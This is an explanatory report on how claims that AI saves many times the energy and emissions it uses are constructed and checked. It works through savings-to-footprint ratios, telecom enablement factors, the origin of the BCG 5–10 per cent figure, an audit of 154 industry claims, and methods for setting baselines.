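# Claims that AI saves many times the energy and emissions it costs: how they are built and how to check them

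## What it means to say that AI saves more than it costs

Companies, public agencies and researchers often claim that artificial intelligence (AI) saves more energy than it uses, or prevents more greenhouse gas emissions than it causes. AI uses energy and causes emissions through the electricity needed to train and run it and the manufacture of its equipment. The savings occur elsewhere, for instance in an office that burns less gas, a lorry fleet that drives shorter routes or a simulation that runs on a smaller computer. People who make the claim usually divide the savings by the energy AI uses or the emissions it causes, and publish the ratio. Published ratios range from about three to more than ten thousand, partly because they compare different things.

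### Three kinds of claim

Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and building-control equipment, made a typical product claim in *The Carbon ROI of AI* (Rambach, 2025). He described machine-learning software that adjusts heating, ventilation and air conditioning in commercial buildings. For an average-sized building, he put the saving at about two tonnes of CO2 a year and the AI system's own emissions at 0.003 tonnes, or three kilograms, roughly what a petrol car emits in twenty kilometres. The saving is therefore 667 times the emissions, which Rambach states as 1:600. In the same article he gives "up to" 1:500 as a general figure and 1:3000 to 1:5000 for a university microgrid (a small local power network), so both of his examples exceed his general maximum. The building-software company Akila (2026) similarly reported that its heating and cooling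 control avoided an average of 69 times its own emissions across 32 sites, with 4 times in France and 121 times in China.

Claims about a computation compare two ways of doing the same calculation. In *A Change in the Weather*, the chip maker NVIDIA states that its AI weather model FourCastNet, once trained, needs 12,000 times less energy per forecast than the Integrated Forecast System, a leading conventional model used in Europe. The saving cannot exceed the energy that the old calculation used. A method that needs 1,000 times less energy already saves 99.9 per cent of that amount, and one that needs 12,000 times less saves 99.99 per cent.

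The broadest form of the claim covers the whole economy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, that would be three to four times the emissions of all data centres, depending on how fast data centres grow, but the agency sees no momentum towards such wide use. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) disputes that AI lowers emissions overall and criticises earlier estimates for leaving out economy-wide emissions.

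### The ratio and its terms

All product and world-economy claims share one form, the savings-to-footprint ratio:

savings-to-footprint ratio = avoided emissions ÷ AI footprint

The ratio of savings to footprint is the avoided emissions divided by the AI footprint. Avoided emissions are the difference between the estimated emissions without the product and the emissions with it. The AI footprint is the emissions from making, training and running the AI system. The ratio can also be calculated using energy instead of emissions. A ratio above one means that the savings exceed the footprint. This is roughly what the World Economic Forum means by "net-positive AI energy", which *What will it take to achieve net-positive AI energy by 2030?* (Basso, Mazurek and Enselme) defines as savings greater than consumption over the whole life cycle.

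When a company adds up the savings of all its customers and divides by its own emissions, the result is an enablement factor. Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues, in *The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT* (2024), write it as

EF = (ER₁ + ER₂ + … + ERₙ) ÷ FP

where ER is the emissions reduction of each customer and FP is the company's footprint. In practice the two halves of the fraction seldom match. The footprint covers everything the company does, while the reductions cover only the services it expects to lower emissions. A factor above one therefore does not prove that the company as a whole lowers emissions, because services that raise its customers' emissions appear nowhere in the sum.

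A ratio also hides the size of the saving. Rambach's ratio of 600 describes a saving of two tonnes, while the IEA's ratio of three or four describes one of more than a billion tonnes. The ratio is very sensitive to the footprint, too. If Schneider Electric halved the three kilograms that its software emits, the ratio would double to more than 1,300, but emissions would fall by only another 1.5 kilograms a year. The American operators Verizon and AT&T both plan to shrink their own footprints towards zero, where the ratio is undefined, so they replaced their target ratios with targets in tonnes. Anyone judging a claim should ask for the difference (avoided emissions minus footprint) as well as the ratio.

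Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is power multiplied by time. NVIDIA puts the power of the British weather service's supercomputer at 2.7 megawatts, so it would use about 65 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day at that power. A method can be much faster without saving energy in the same proportion, because the machine it runs on may draw more power.

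Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), a unit that converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. A million tonnes is 1 Mt and a billion is 1 Gt. Energy and emissions are not interchangeable, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant causes far more emissions than one from a nuclear plant. Speakers still mix them. On the podcast *Climate Confident*, hosted by Tom Raftery, Schneider Electric's AI chief described the 1-to-500 ratio as "between the carbon emitted to run the model versus energy saved". This compares carbon with energy, so the ratio can't be interpreted without knowing the units.

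Direct effects come from the digital system's own life cycle and always add emissions. Indirect effects are the changes the system causes elsewhere, which can add or reduce emissions. Some standards divide indirect effects into second-order and higher-order effects. The French telephone company Orange gives the example of remote working, where fewer commutes are a second-order effect and an employee's move to a second home in the country is a higher-order effect, a change in behaviour that remote working makes possible. Both are counted as indirect in this report. Paccou and Roussilhe (2024), in *AI-Powered HVAC in Educational Buildings*, use the same division into direct and indirect for Stockholm schools and calculate a ratio of just over 60.

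The kind of AI also matters. Traditional AI means narrow models that predict, recognise or control something, such as the heating in a building. Generative AI means general systems that produce text, images or code, and it usually needs far more computing. Rambach notes that streamlined models often suffice for his company's purposes. Savings from traditional AI therefore give no evidence about chatbots. In a study commissioned by environmental groups, the climate analyst Ketan Joshi found no example of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing substantial and verifiable cuts in emissions, according to Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026).

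### Five steps from a mechanism to a number

The most thorough way to estimate avoided emissions is to do two full life-cycle assessments, one of the world with the product and one of the world without it. That takes a lot of time, and most companies use a shortcut, which Bieser and colleagues break down into five steps. To illustrate the steps, suppose a firm sells an AI heating controller to offices with gas boilers.

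1. Choose a lever, meaning a mechanism by which the product lowers emissions. The controller turns the heating down when it predicts that rooms will be empty.
2. Estimate the baseline, the emissions without the product. An average office would burn 500 MWh of gas a year. At 0.2 tCO2e per MWh, that makes 100 tCO2e.
3. Estimate the effect per unit. In a trial, offices with the controller used 8 per cent less gas than before, so each office avoids 8 tCO2e a year.
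4. Estimate adoption. The firm has sold 1,000 controllers, which gives 8,000 tCO2e.
5. Subtract rebound, the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or easier. Some tenants use the lower bills to keep their rooms warmer. The firm puts this at 15 per cent of the saving, or 1,200 tCO2e, which leaves 6,800.

The firm estimates that training and running the software emits 34 tCO2e a year across all customers. It divides 6,800 by 34 and advertises a ratio of 200.

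The calculation is avoided emissions = offices × baseline × percentage saved × (1 − rebound). Because the four terms are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If each term is a fifth too high, the result is about twice what it should be, even though no single error is large.

Larger shifts come from decisions about what to count. If caretakers would have reset the old timers anyway and saved 3 per cent without any AI, the controller is responsible for saving 5 tCO2e per office instead of 8, and the ratio falls to 125. If also only 600 of the 1,000 offices leave the controller switched on while the firm's computing goes on as before, the ratio falls to 75. Including the manufacture of a control box for each of the 1,000 offices, at 0.2 tCO2e a year spread over its lifetime, raises the footprint from 34 to 234 tCO2e and lowers the ratio to 11. The advertised ratio of 200 and the final ratio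 of 11 are both based on the same 8 per cent saving measured in the trial.

Bieser and colleagues point out that the procedure could also quantify the effect of a service that raises emissions, such as personalised advertising that leads people to buy more. Companies rarely use it that way because they start by asking how their customers can save.

### The telecoms origin

The ratio is older than the current interest in AI. It became popular in information and communication technology (ICT), where companies wanted to show that their networks and data centres did more good than harm. *SMART 2020*, a 2008 report from the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an industry group, forecast that the sector would produce about 2.7 per cent of global emissions in 2020 and could make possible cuts elsewhere of about 15 per cent, more than five times as much. GeSI's 2015 report, *SMARTer2030*,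 forecast a 20 per cent cut in global emissions by 2030 against a footprint of 1.97 per cent, or about ten tonnes saved for every tonne emitted.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has repeated that number as 12,080 Mt of possible reductions by 2030, 9.7 times the sector's direct emissions. Orange, whose staff helped to draft an ITU standard for such assessments, is more doubtful, and lists cherry-picked uses and a lack of data on observed behaviour among the possible biases. The number was a forecast of what could happen fifteen years later, not a measurement.

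The mobile industry went further and claimed savings that had already occurred. *The Enablement Effect* (2019), which the operators' association GSMA produced with the consultancy Carbon Trust, estimated that mobile technology avoided 2,135 Mt of emissions in 2018, almost ten times the roughly 220 Mt that networks and handsets emitted. GSMA extrapolated the global total from 14 countries. About half of it depends on how having a smartphone changes what people do, for which the Carbon Trust surveyed more than 6,000 people in seven countries.

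One item shows how much this depends on the baseline. GSMA attributes 10 per cent of the total, about 214 Mt, to people who share accommodation on short stays and holidays. That saving alone is nearly as large as the footprint of the entire mobile sector, provided that the guests would otherwise have taken the same trip and slept in a hotel. GSMA also presents its result as a doubling since 2015, when a similar study found a ratio of five. But the earlier study covered only Europe and North America, so some of the increase may come from the wider geographic coverage.

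Individual telecom operators publish their own enablement factors. For 2020, Swisscom reported 2.9, BT 3.1, AT&T 5.4, Deutsche Telekom 7.1 and Japan's NTT 10.5. The gap was wider in 2019, when Swisscom reported 1.5 and NTT 12.5. These firms sell much the same service, and it is hard to believe that NTT's connections save eight times as much per tonne emitted as Swisscom's.

Bieser and colleagues, who compared the reports of eight operators, attribute the differences largely to choices in the calculation. Telefónica counted five services and BT 37. AT&T included ten in transport, energy and buildings, where Swisscom had none. BT also counted the emissions it saved by making its SIM cards smaller, although this reduced its own footprint, not its customers'. Some operators leave their supply chains out of the denominator. AT&T, Vodafone and BT usually claim the whole saving from a service, although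 a video call, for example, also needs a laptop, a camera and someone else's software. All three state that they do not systematically consider rebound.

Outside events also change the factors. Swisscom's nearly doubled between 2019 and 2020, which the company attributes to the pandemic keeping people at home. Its network made home working possible, but people left their offices because of the virus and a government order. The factor includes all the resulting savings as if the network alone had caused them.

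It is unknown how much each of these choices contributes to the gap between 2.9 and 10.5. The operators do not publish their detailed calculations, so Bieser and colleagues could not recompute any of the factors, though they think the claims are probably too optimistic. NTT reported the highest figure for 2020, but its sustainability reports do not list the services it counted.

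## Tracing a headline figure to its source

A reader can usually find out where a figure came from, even when nobody can recompute it because the calculation is secret. Tracing the source should come before the other checks, because arguing about a number's baseline is pointless if nobody measured or modelled the number.

Tracing a figure starts with writing down exactly what the speaker claims. The note should give the quantity with its unit and, for a percentage, what it is a percentage of, since 5 per cent of one company's emissions is very different from 5 per cent of the world's. It should give the year, which shows whether the speaker means the past or a forecast, and state whether the tonnes are per year or a running total. It should also record whether the speaker said AI "did" or "could" make the saving, and which type of AI is meant, since traditional and generative systems differ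 so much in their footprints. The reader then follows the citations back to the first document that contains data, noting every change of wording on the way.

### The claim that AI could cut emissions by 5 to 10 per cent

In April 2025 Google published policy advice for the European Union. Kroeber-Riel (2025), Google's vice president for government affairs in Europe, introduced it in *The AI opportunity for Europe's climate goals*. She wrote that, according to "studies", AI "could help" mitigate 5 to 10 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, as much as the EU emits in a year. She did not specify a type of AI.

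The range had appeared in November 2023 in a report by Google and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG states on its website that Google both commissioned and co-wrote the report. *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) took the 5 to 10 per cent from "a 2021 BCG study". It also cited two other estimates. PwC and Microsoft had put the potential reduction from using AI in four sectors at 4 per cent of global emissions. Capgemini, another consultancy, had surveyed executives whose companies already used AI for climate purposes, and they believed that it could cut emissions by 15.9 per cent within three to five years. Neither estimate confirms the BCG range, because the first is below it and the second is above it and based on opinions.

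The 2021 study is *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, an article for business readers on BCG's website by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. The claim is based entirely on one sentence, in which they wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. They did not state how many clients they meant, in which industries, over what period, or how the cuts were measured.

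They then applied the range of 5 to 10 per cent to global emissions of about 53 Gt a year, which gave a saving of 2.6 to 5.3 Gt "if AI were applied to all emissions". The 53 Gt includes emissions from forest clearing and home boilers, as well as methane from cattle. BCG's clients are organisations that hired a consultancy, and Degot and colleagues point out that large companies are especially well placed to use AI because they have huge data sets. Results from such companies are a poor guide to what a small farm could achieve.

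The article describes two clients in detail, and neither cut its emissions by as much as 5 per cent. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3 per cent, or about 230,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, and its costs by $40 million. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5 per cent, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes, and saved $5 million to $10 million. The oil company's figures imply total emissions of roughly 360,000 tonnes, which is very little for a "major European" producer. The percentage therefore probably refers to one site or one part of the business.

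Degot and colleagues attribute the steelmaker's modest result to the progress it had made before it adopted AI, and they calculate that the steel industry as a whole could cut 5 to 10 per cent. They may be right, but they describe no steel plant that has cut that much. Extrapolating from the two documented cases, with cuts of 1 to 3 per cent, would have given a world total of 0.5 to 1.6 Gt, less than a third of the published range. That forecast would have been no more reliable, because two clients can't represent the world economy either.

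The article also puts a value on the savings. BCG estimated that applying AI to "corporate sustainability" would bring companies $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion in extra revenue and lower costs by 2030. Degot and colleagues added $208 billion to $424 billion for the avoided emissions by multiplying 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes by $80. That is the price per tonne BCG expected to pay in 2030 to have greenhouse gases permanently removed from the air under its own net-zero pledge. They gave the price in the EU's emissions trading system at the time as about $30, which would value the same tonnes at $78 billion to $159 billion. Companies would save the amount added for avoided emissions only if they otherwise had to pay for every tonne they emit. This amount is calculated from the tonnes, so it is not further evidence for the tonnage estimate.

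### How the wording changed

Degot and colleagues gave no year for the cut in emissions. Their article gives 2030 as the date for the money and the end of the decade as the deadline for the world to halve its emissions. In 2022 BCG still presented the range as a share "of an organization's carbon footprint" and gave a world total only on the condition that companies scaled it globally. A year later, BCG's report with Google presented the range as a share of global emissions by 2030 and attributed it to a study. Kroeber-Riel attributed it to "studies", in the plural.

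News sites changed the claim further. *Artificial Intelligence can reduce CO2 by 10% by 2030*, on the Italian site FIRSTonline, reported the 2.6 to 5.3 Gt as the total that companies would avoid "between now and 2030". The same article gives this as 5 to 10 per cent of emissions, but that is its share of 53 Gt, which is one year's emissions. Spread over ten years, it would be only about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the total. After Google's announcement in 2025, *Google Releases AI Policy Roadmap to Help EU Achieve Climate Neutrality*, in ESG News, said that AI "can mitigate up to 10%", which changes "could" to "can" and drops the lower end of the range.

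The German technology site heise online changed the claim from AI to generative AI. Its article *Climate neutrality in the EU* reported that Google had said generative AI could achieve the 5 to 10 per cent cut in emissions. The error probably arose because Kroeber-Riel put two forecasts in one sentence, one of the emissions cut from AI and one of a €1.2 trillion gain for Europe's economy from generative AI. BCG had defined AI much more broadly. In 2022 it included "advanced analytics", which covers ordinary statistical methods, and Dannouni and colleagues did the same. The steelmaker's savings came from sensors and process controls rather than a chatbot.

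The number also entered policy and public debate. Ketan Joshi, who followed Google's links back to the BCG article, found the claim in published papers, in Fortune magazine and in many of Google's own talks. In a December 2023 Fortune commentary, Google's sustainability chief and BCG's global chair urged governments to promote the use of AI and suggested that this might be one of the most effective climate measures available (Brandt and Lesser, 2023). Google's *The AI Opportunity for Europe's Climate Goals*, the policy advice that Kroeber-Riel announced, recommends that European policymakers ease barriers to private deployment of AI in energy, industry, transport and agriculture. Google and BCG both sell AI services, so they gain if governments follow the advice.

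By April 2026 Google's executives were citing a different figure. In *AI’s Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) write that AI in power, food and mobility could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035, according to "a 2025 study in Nature". The study, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, appeared in *npj Climate Action*, a different journal from the same publisher. This citation does lead to a published model with stated assumptions, so readers can examine how the number was derived. The range is close to the old one, but it covers three sectors rather than all emissions and is for a date five years later.

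### An audit of 154 claims

Joshi (2026) then asked how often such claims cite good evidence. For *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi searched for prominent publications that present AI as a benefit to the climate and chose eight. Four came from Microsoft: its 2025 sustainability report, a 2023 "playbook", a section of its website and a comment piece in *Nature* by one of its scientists. Two were chapters of a single IEA report, *Energy and AI*. The others were Google's 2025 environmental report and the article by Stern and colleagues.

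In September and October 2025 he extracted every written claim that AI helps to lower emissions, 154 in all, and sorted them by type of AI and evidence cited. Where a claim had several references, he recorded the strongest. He found that 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic work, 29 per cent cited corporate publications and 8 per cent cited other sources, such as news media, campaign groups or unpublished papers. The remaining 36 per cent cited nothing (the shares total 99 because of rounding).

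Only 4 of the 154 claims concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general tools such as ChatGPT. All four came from Microsoft's playbook, and one was that the company's coding assistant helps developers write code up to 55 per cent faster, a claim about speed rather than emissions. Joshi classed the other 150 as traditional AI, including 17 whose exact type was unclear and some uses of generative models for narrow tasks, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. He combines this count with a Schneider Electric projection in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. He concludes that companies use the benefits of traditional AI to justify the growth of generative AI, and that society could have those benefits without most of that growth.

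Some of Joshi's best examples come from the IEA report, which cites many published papers but also much weaker sources. The agency wrote that AI tools could avoid up to 50 per cent of building material waste and cited "Usman, 2024". The reference looks like a paper but leads to the website of Construct Estimates, a company that estimates building costs, where Joshi found no primary evidence. The agency also reported that AI had cut fuel consumption by 5 per cent across the cruise company Carnival's fleet, citing Sailor Speaks, a website that names no human authors. The saving may still be real, and Carnival's own fuel records would be the place to check it. Joshi also criticises the baseline behind Google's claim for its solar mapping tool.

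### How far the audit can be trusted

Six environmental and campaign groups commissioned the audit, and its title and tone are theirs as much as Joshi's, so the counting is worth checking. *NEW REPORT* (Joshi, 2026), the post that announced the audit, links to the raw data, so anyone can classify the claims themselves and compare the results.

The choice of sources is harder to correct for. Joshi chose eight documents for their prominence and within the time he had, and half are Microsoft's, so his percentages describe only those documents, not the whole industry. He left out a well-known 2019 survey of climate uses of machine learning by David Rolnick and colleagues because they had not claimed a net benefit. Including it would probably have raised the share of claims with published references. He also counted statements that mention no cut in emissions, such as that AI could make nuclear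 power cheaper to develop. Writers seldom cite evidence for an emissions cut they have not claimed, so this choice probably raised the share of claims without a source.

More important, Joshi's audit recorded whether each claim had a reference and what kind it was, not whether the claim was true. A claim without a reference can be true, and a published paper can contain nothing more than a simulation. The Green Web Foundation, one of the groups that commissioned the audit, announced it under a headline that called 74 per cent of the industry's claims "unproven". That figure covers every claim that did not cite a published academic paper, including claims that cite a company's report, which could contain sound measurements. The headline also implies that the other 26 per cent are proven, but the audit did not test those either.

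Joshi also left out the modelling. The estimates of billions of tonnes, including the IEA's for 2035, come from models, and his audit covers only written claims, mostly examples and case studies. He argues that weak examples cast doubt on the models because many models build on them. That is plausible, but he did not trace which examples went into which model, so his statement that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" goes further than his data. Elsewhere he is more careful and writes that many of the examples cite published work, some of it with measured real-world reductions. Counting claims also ignores their size, so 150 small savings count for more than one very large one.

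The audit's findings also changed as others repeated them. DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI ‘Greenwashing’* applies the 26 per cent figure to claims "made by big tech companies", although the sample includes claims from the IEA and Stern's article. DeSmog also reports that no "generative systems" had produced substantial cuts, but Joshi's finding covered only consumer generative systems. He had classed narrow generative systems as traditional AI.

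When journalists asked about the audit, a Google spokesperson said that the company's estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process" and that it has published its methodology, according to Inside Telecom's *Green Claims Cannot Mask AI’s Carbon Footprint*. Google (2025) had set out its principles for estimating the emissions that its products help others to avoid. These principles apply to figures such as the 26 Mt that Google attributes to five of its products in 2024. They do not cover the 5 to 10 per cent figure, which came from BCG's experience with its clients, so Google's reply does not address that part of the criticism. National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change* reports that Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

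### Ranking the evidence

Joshi treated a published academic paper as the strongest kind of reference, but to judge a saving, it is more useful to ask what was measured, by whom and against what comparison. A company report based on meter readings can be better evidence than a journal article based on a simulation.

| Rank | What supports the figure | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the speaker gives no source | Anything |
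| 2 | A source without data, such as a web page or "experience" | The number may be a guess |
| 3 | A model or simulation with published assumptions | The assumptions may not hold in practice |
| 4 | The seller's measurements before and after installation | Weather, output or other improvements may explain the change |
| 5 | Measurements against a control group, by the seller or a partner | The seller may count only the favourable cases |
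| 6 | Measurements against a control group, by an independent party | The result may not hold elsewhere |

A claim can rank no higher than the weakest step it depends on. The BCG claim depends on clients having achieved cuts of 5 to 10 per cent and on similar cuts being likely everywhere else. The only evidence for the clients' cuts is the consultants' word, which is rank 2, and there is no evidence for the rest of the world. The two client cases reach rank 4 at best, but they support only the much smaller claim that one steelmaker saved 3 per cent and one oil company saved 1 to 1.5 per cent.

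Google's work on aircraft contrails, the line-shaped clouds that form behind aeroplanes and warm the climate, ranks higher. Its researchers built models that forecast where contrails will form, and American Airlines used the forecasts to plan flights in a trial of 2,400 scheduled transatlantic flights. Vahdat and colleagues report that the flights that successfully flew the avoidance plans formed contrails at a rate 62 per cent lower than the control group's. The claim concerns an actual result, specifies the kind of AI and includes a comparison. It belongs at rank 5 because Google and its partners ran the trial themselves.

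The figure's weak point is that it covers only flights that "successfully flew" the plan. These flights may differ from the rest, for example because the weather that day left more room for a detour. The reduction is also smaller across all flights offered a plan than among those that followed it. If one flight in four followed its plan and the others formed contrails at the usual rate, the overall reduction would be about 15 per cent.

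The trial also measured contrails, not warming. Vahdat and colleagues put contrails at roughly 35 per cent of aviation's effect on global warming. Cutting contrails by 62 per cent on every flight in the world would therefore remove about 22 per cent of that effect, if all contrails warmed the climate equally and the detours burned no extra fuel. Those assumptions are untested, which puts the 22 per cent claim at rank 3.

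## Setting the baseline

A meter can show how much energy a building used with an AI system switched on. No meter can show how much the same building would have used in the same year without it, because that year never happened. Someone has to estimate that second figure, the baseline, and subtract:

saving = baseline − measured use

*Net Zero Initiative for IT* (Benedini, Maquet and colleagues, 2024), a guide to avoided emissions from the consultancy Carbone 4, calls such reference situations "by construction, counterfactual". Better meters improve the measured figure but not the baseline. Any error in the baseline carries over into the estimated saving, and it matters most when the saving is small. If the baseline is 1 per cent too high, a true saving of 10 per cent looks like 11 per cent, but a true saving of 2 per cent looks like 3 per cent, an overstatement of half.

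A hypothetical office used 1,000 MWh in the year before its owner installed an AI heating controller and 900 MWh in the year after. The 900 MWh is a meter reading, and only the baseline changes in what follows.

### Last year's consumption

The simplest baseline is what the building used before:

saving = E_before − E_after = 1,000 − 900 = 100 MWh, or 10 per cent

Comparing a building's energy bills from the years before and after an AI controller was installed costs nothing, and anyone with the bills can check the result. But the comparison assumes that nothing else changed between the two years. If the second winter was milder, a tenant moved out or the owner replaced the windows, it counts the resulting savings as the controller's.

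Google uses a before-and-after comparison for Green Light, a tool that recommends better traffic light timings. According to *AI for sustainability*, a Google web page on its products, the company collects data on vehicle movements for at least three weeks before and three weeks after a city changes the timing, then uses the data to calculate fuel use. Google estimates that the tool saved over 13,000 tCO2e in 2025. Because the two periods are short and close together, slow changes such as newer cars have little time to affect the result, but a school holiday or roadworks in one period could easily distort it. The Stockholm schools calculation by Paccou and Roussilhe also uses a before-and-after comparison.

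The older the baseline, the weaker the assumption becomes. The British operator BT estimates the savings from home working with a 2011 survey, and assumes that people would otherwise have gone to the office on every day they worked at home. Bieser and colleagues object that remote work may already have influenced where people lived by 2011, and so how far they commuted. They also report the ITU's objection to fixed baselines in general. For example, a company that pulls out of a country makes fewer business trips there, whatever video software it uses.

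### Adjusting for weather

Analysts usually measure the severity of a winter in heating degree days. A day that averages five degrees below a chosen outdoor temperature counts as five degree days, and the year's total is the sum over all days. They then fit a line to the monthly bills from before the installation:

E = a + b × HDD + error

Here E is energy use, HDD is the number of heating degree days, a is the use that does not depend on the cold (lighting, lifts, hot water) and b is the extra energy for each degree day. Suppose a is 50 MWh a month, or 600 a year, and b is 0.2 MWh. The year before the installation had 2,000 degree days, so the equation gives 600 + 400 = 1,000 MWh. The year after was milder, with 1,800 degree days, so the equation gives 600 + 360 = 960 MWh. The saving is now 60 MWh, or about 6 per cent.

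A building with air conditioning needs a similar term for hot days, and an analyst can add others for occupancy or opening hours. The effect of anything left out of the equation is still counted in the saving. The equation also gives only an estimate. If its predictions for a whole year are typically off by 3 per cent, or about 29 MWh, a saving of 60 MWh is larger than the error, though not by much, while a saving of 20 MWh could be error alone. A single year is often too short for this reason. For connected thermostats, Benedini and colleagues recommend at least three years, to allow for differences in weather.

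### Projecting a trend

Energy use in many buildings drifts up or down for years. To allow for that, the analyst adds a term for time:

E = a + b × HDD + g × t + error

where t counts the years and g is the yearly change. If the office's weather-adjusted use had been growing by 2 per cent a year, the baseline rises from 960 to 979 MWh and the saving to 79 MWh, or 8 per cent. If a longer run of bills shows a fall of 2 per cent a year instead, the baseline is 941 MWh and the saving only 41 MWh, or 4 per cent. Whoever picks the years can nearly double the result.

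The ITU nevertheless prefers projections to fixed baselines, because projections allow for changes that would have happened anyway. It recommends calculating several baselines when several futures are equally likely. For the office, that would mean publishing a range of 4 to 8 per cent.

A rising projection also lets a company report avoided emissions while its emissions go up, so Benedini and colleagues split the total in two. In their example, an activity emitted 10 units in the past, would have emitted 12 without the product and emits 7 with it. Of the 5 units avoided, 3 are a real reduction and 2 are a "lower increase", meaning growth that did not take place. They allow a company to claim the lower increase only if it did not help to cause the growth, and if it updates the baseline every year or takes the projection from independent, peer-reviewed research. They give the example of a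 company that fails the first condition because it sells better compression for ultra-high-definition video. The product saves data compared with a future in which everyone streams in that quality, but it may be part of the reason they do.

A company can report large avoided emissions while its total emissions grow, as Google does for its own operations. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) compares actual emissions with "a scenario where we didn't take action", and estimates that measures such as efficient hardware, efficient software and clean energy purchases avoided over 58 Mt of emissions in 2025. Google's announcement, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, estimates that the footprint the company uses for its climate targets would have been five times larger without these measures. But the total footprint grew, according to *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI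 Story in Two*, an article in the newsletter The Heart of Tech. Measured against the previous year, all of the 58 Mt is therefore a smaller increase, not a cut. The scenario is also hard to believe, because a company with Google's electricity bill would have bought more efficient chips even without a climate target.

### Comparing with similar buildings

Instead of listing everything that might have changed, an analyst can look at buildings that went through the same year without the AI controller. Call their average consumption C:

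baseline = E_before × (C_after ÷ C_before)

Suppose that similar untreated offices in the same city also averaged 1,000 MWh before. Mild weather took them to 960, and they then fell a further 3 per cent, to 931, perhaps because energy prices rose or people worked at home more. The baseline for the treated office is therefore 931 MWh, and the saving shrinks to 31 MWh, or about 3 per cent. Economists often write the same calculation as a difference in differences:

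saving = (E_before − E_after) − (C_before − C_after) = 100 − 69 = 31 MWh

The analyst doesn't need to know why the untreated offices used less energy, but must assume that the treated office would have followed the same path without the AI controller. The analyst can partly test this assumption by checking whether energy use in the treated and untreated offices moved together in earlier years. This test does not detect other changes that coincide with the installation. For example, an owner who buys an AI controller may well hire an energy manager or insulate the roof in the same year.

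For some savings, a comparison group is the only workable baseline. Whether an aircraft leaves a contrail depends on the humidity of the air it crosses that day, so last year's flights are a poor baseline. In a trial of 70 test flights, which Google ran before its larger trial of 2,400 flights, those rerouted using its AI forecasts produced 54 per cent fewer kilometres of contrail than control flights without the forecasts. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) adds that the rerouted flights burned 2 per cent more fuel on average than the control flights.

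### Random assignment

The surest way to make two groups comparable is to let chance decide which buildings get the controller. The saving is then simply the difference between the averages:

saving = average use of the control group − average use of the treated group

Random assignment spreads diligent managers, leaky windows and departing tenants across both groups, along with differences that nobody recorded. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and it shrinks as the groups grow.

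Detecting a small saving takes a large trial. If the yearly change in a building's energy use typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, a trial needs about 16 buildings in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of 10 per cent, and about 175 to detect a saving of 3 per cent. Sellers rarely run such trials, partly because of the numbers required and partly because they would have to withhold the product from half of the willing customers. A cheaper design is to install the product in every building but in random order, so that the buildings still waiting serve as the control group.

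The owner of a single building can set a baseline by randomly choosing which weeks the AI runs the heating and which weeks the old controller does. Walls and floors store heat from one week to the next, so it is sensible to discard the data from the first day or two after each switch.

Analysts must keep every building in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the caretaker turned the AI off after a month. Dropping those buildings would bias the result in the same way as counting only the flights that followed their contrail-avoidance plans.

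### The best conventional alternative

All the baselines so far describe a building whose owner does nothing in particular about the heating. But an owner with money to spend could also have paid a technician to retune the existing controller. Suppose that this would have brought the office to 915 MWh:

saving = E_conventional − E_AI = 915 − 900 = 15 MWh, or 1.6 per cent

The table gives the saving against each baseline, and the savings-to-footprint ratio if the AI system itself uses 0.5 MWh a year.

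| Baseline | Use without AI (MWh) | Saving (MWh) | Saving (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's consumption | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 200 |
| Adjusted for weather | 960 | 60 | 6.3 | 120 |
| Weather plus 2 per cent growth | 979 | 79 | 8.1 | 158 |
| Similar untreated buildings | 931 | 31 | 3.4 | 62 |
| Retuned ordinary controller | 915 | 15 | 1.6 | 30 |

The right baseline depends on the question and is not always the lowest figure. A buyer choosing between an AI controller and a technician needs the last row. Estimating how much the controllers already installed have lowered emissions requires knowing what their owners would have done without them, and many would have done nothing. If three in ten would have had the old system retuned and the rest would have done nothing, the baseline is the weighted average, 0.3 × 915 + 0.7 × 931 = 926 MWh, and the saving is about 3 per cent. Benedini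 and colleagues take this approach when they require a baseline to include low-tech alternatives as part of the market mix. It is difficult to find out how many owners would have chosen each option, and doing so usually takes a survey of customers.

The saving claimed for fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps depends on the same kind of judgement. Google compares the fuel drivers used on its recommended routes with the fuel its model predicts for the fastest routes, and estimates a saving of over 3 million tCO2e in 2025. This assumes that everyone who took the recommended route would otherwise have taken the fastest one. Some would have taken the recommended route anyway, because they know the road or it is shorter. If a third of the saving came from such drivers, the estimate would be about 1 million tonnes too high.

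Comparing AI with a poor alternative, such as a badly tuned heating controller, can exaggerate its savings. In simulation research, the poor alternative is often a slow conventional program.

### Volunteers, showcase sites and observation

Even a well-chosen baseline can mislead if the sites are unusual. Bieser and colleagues quote an earlier warning that volunteers, and people who know they are being observed, can skew the results of case studies.

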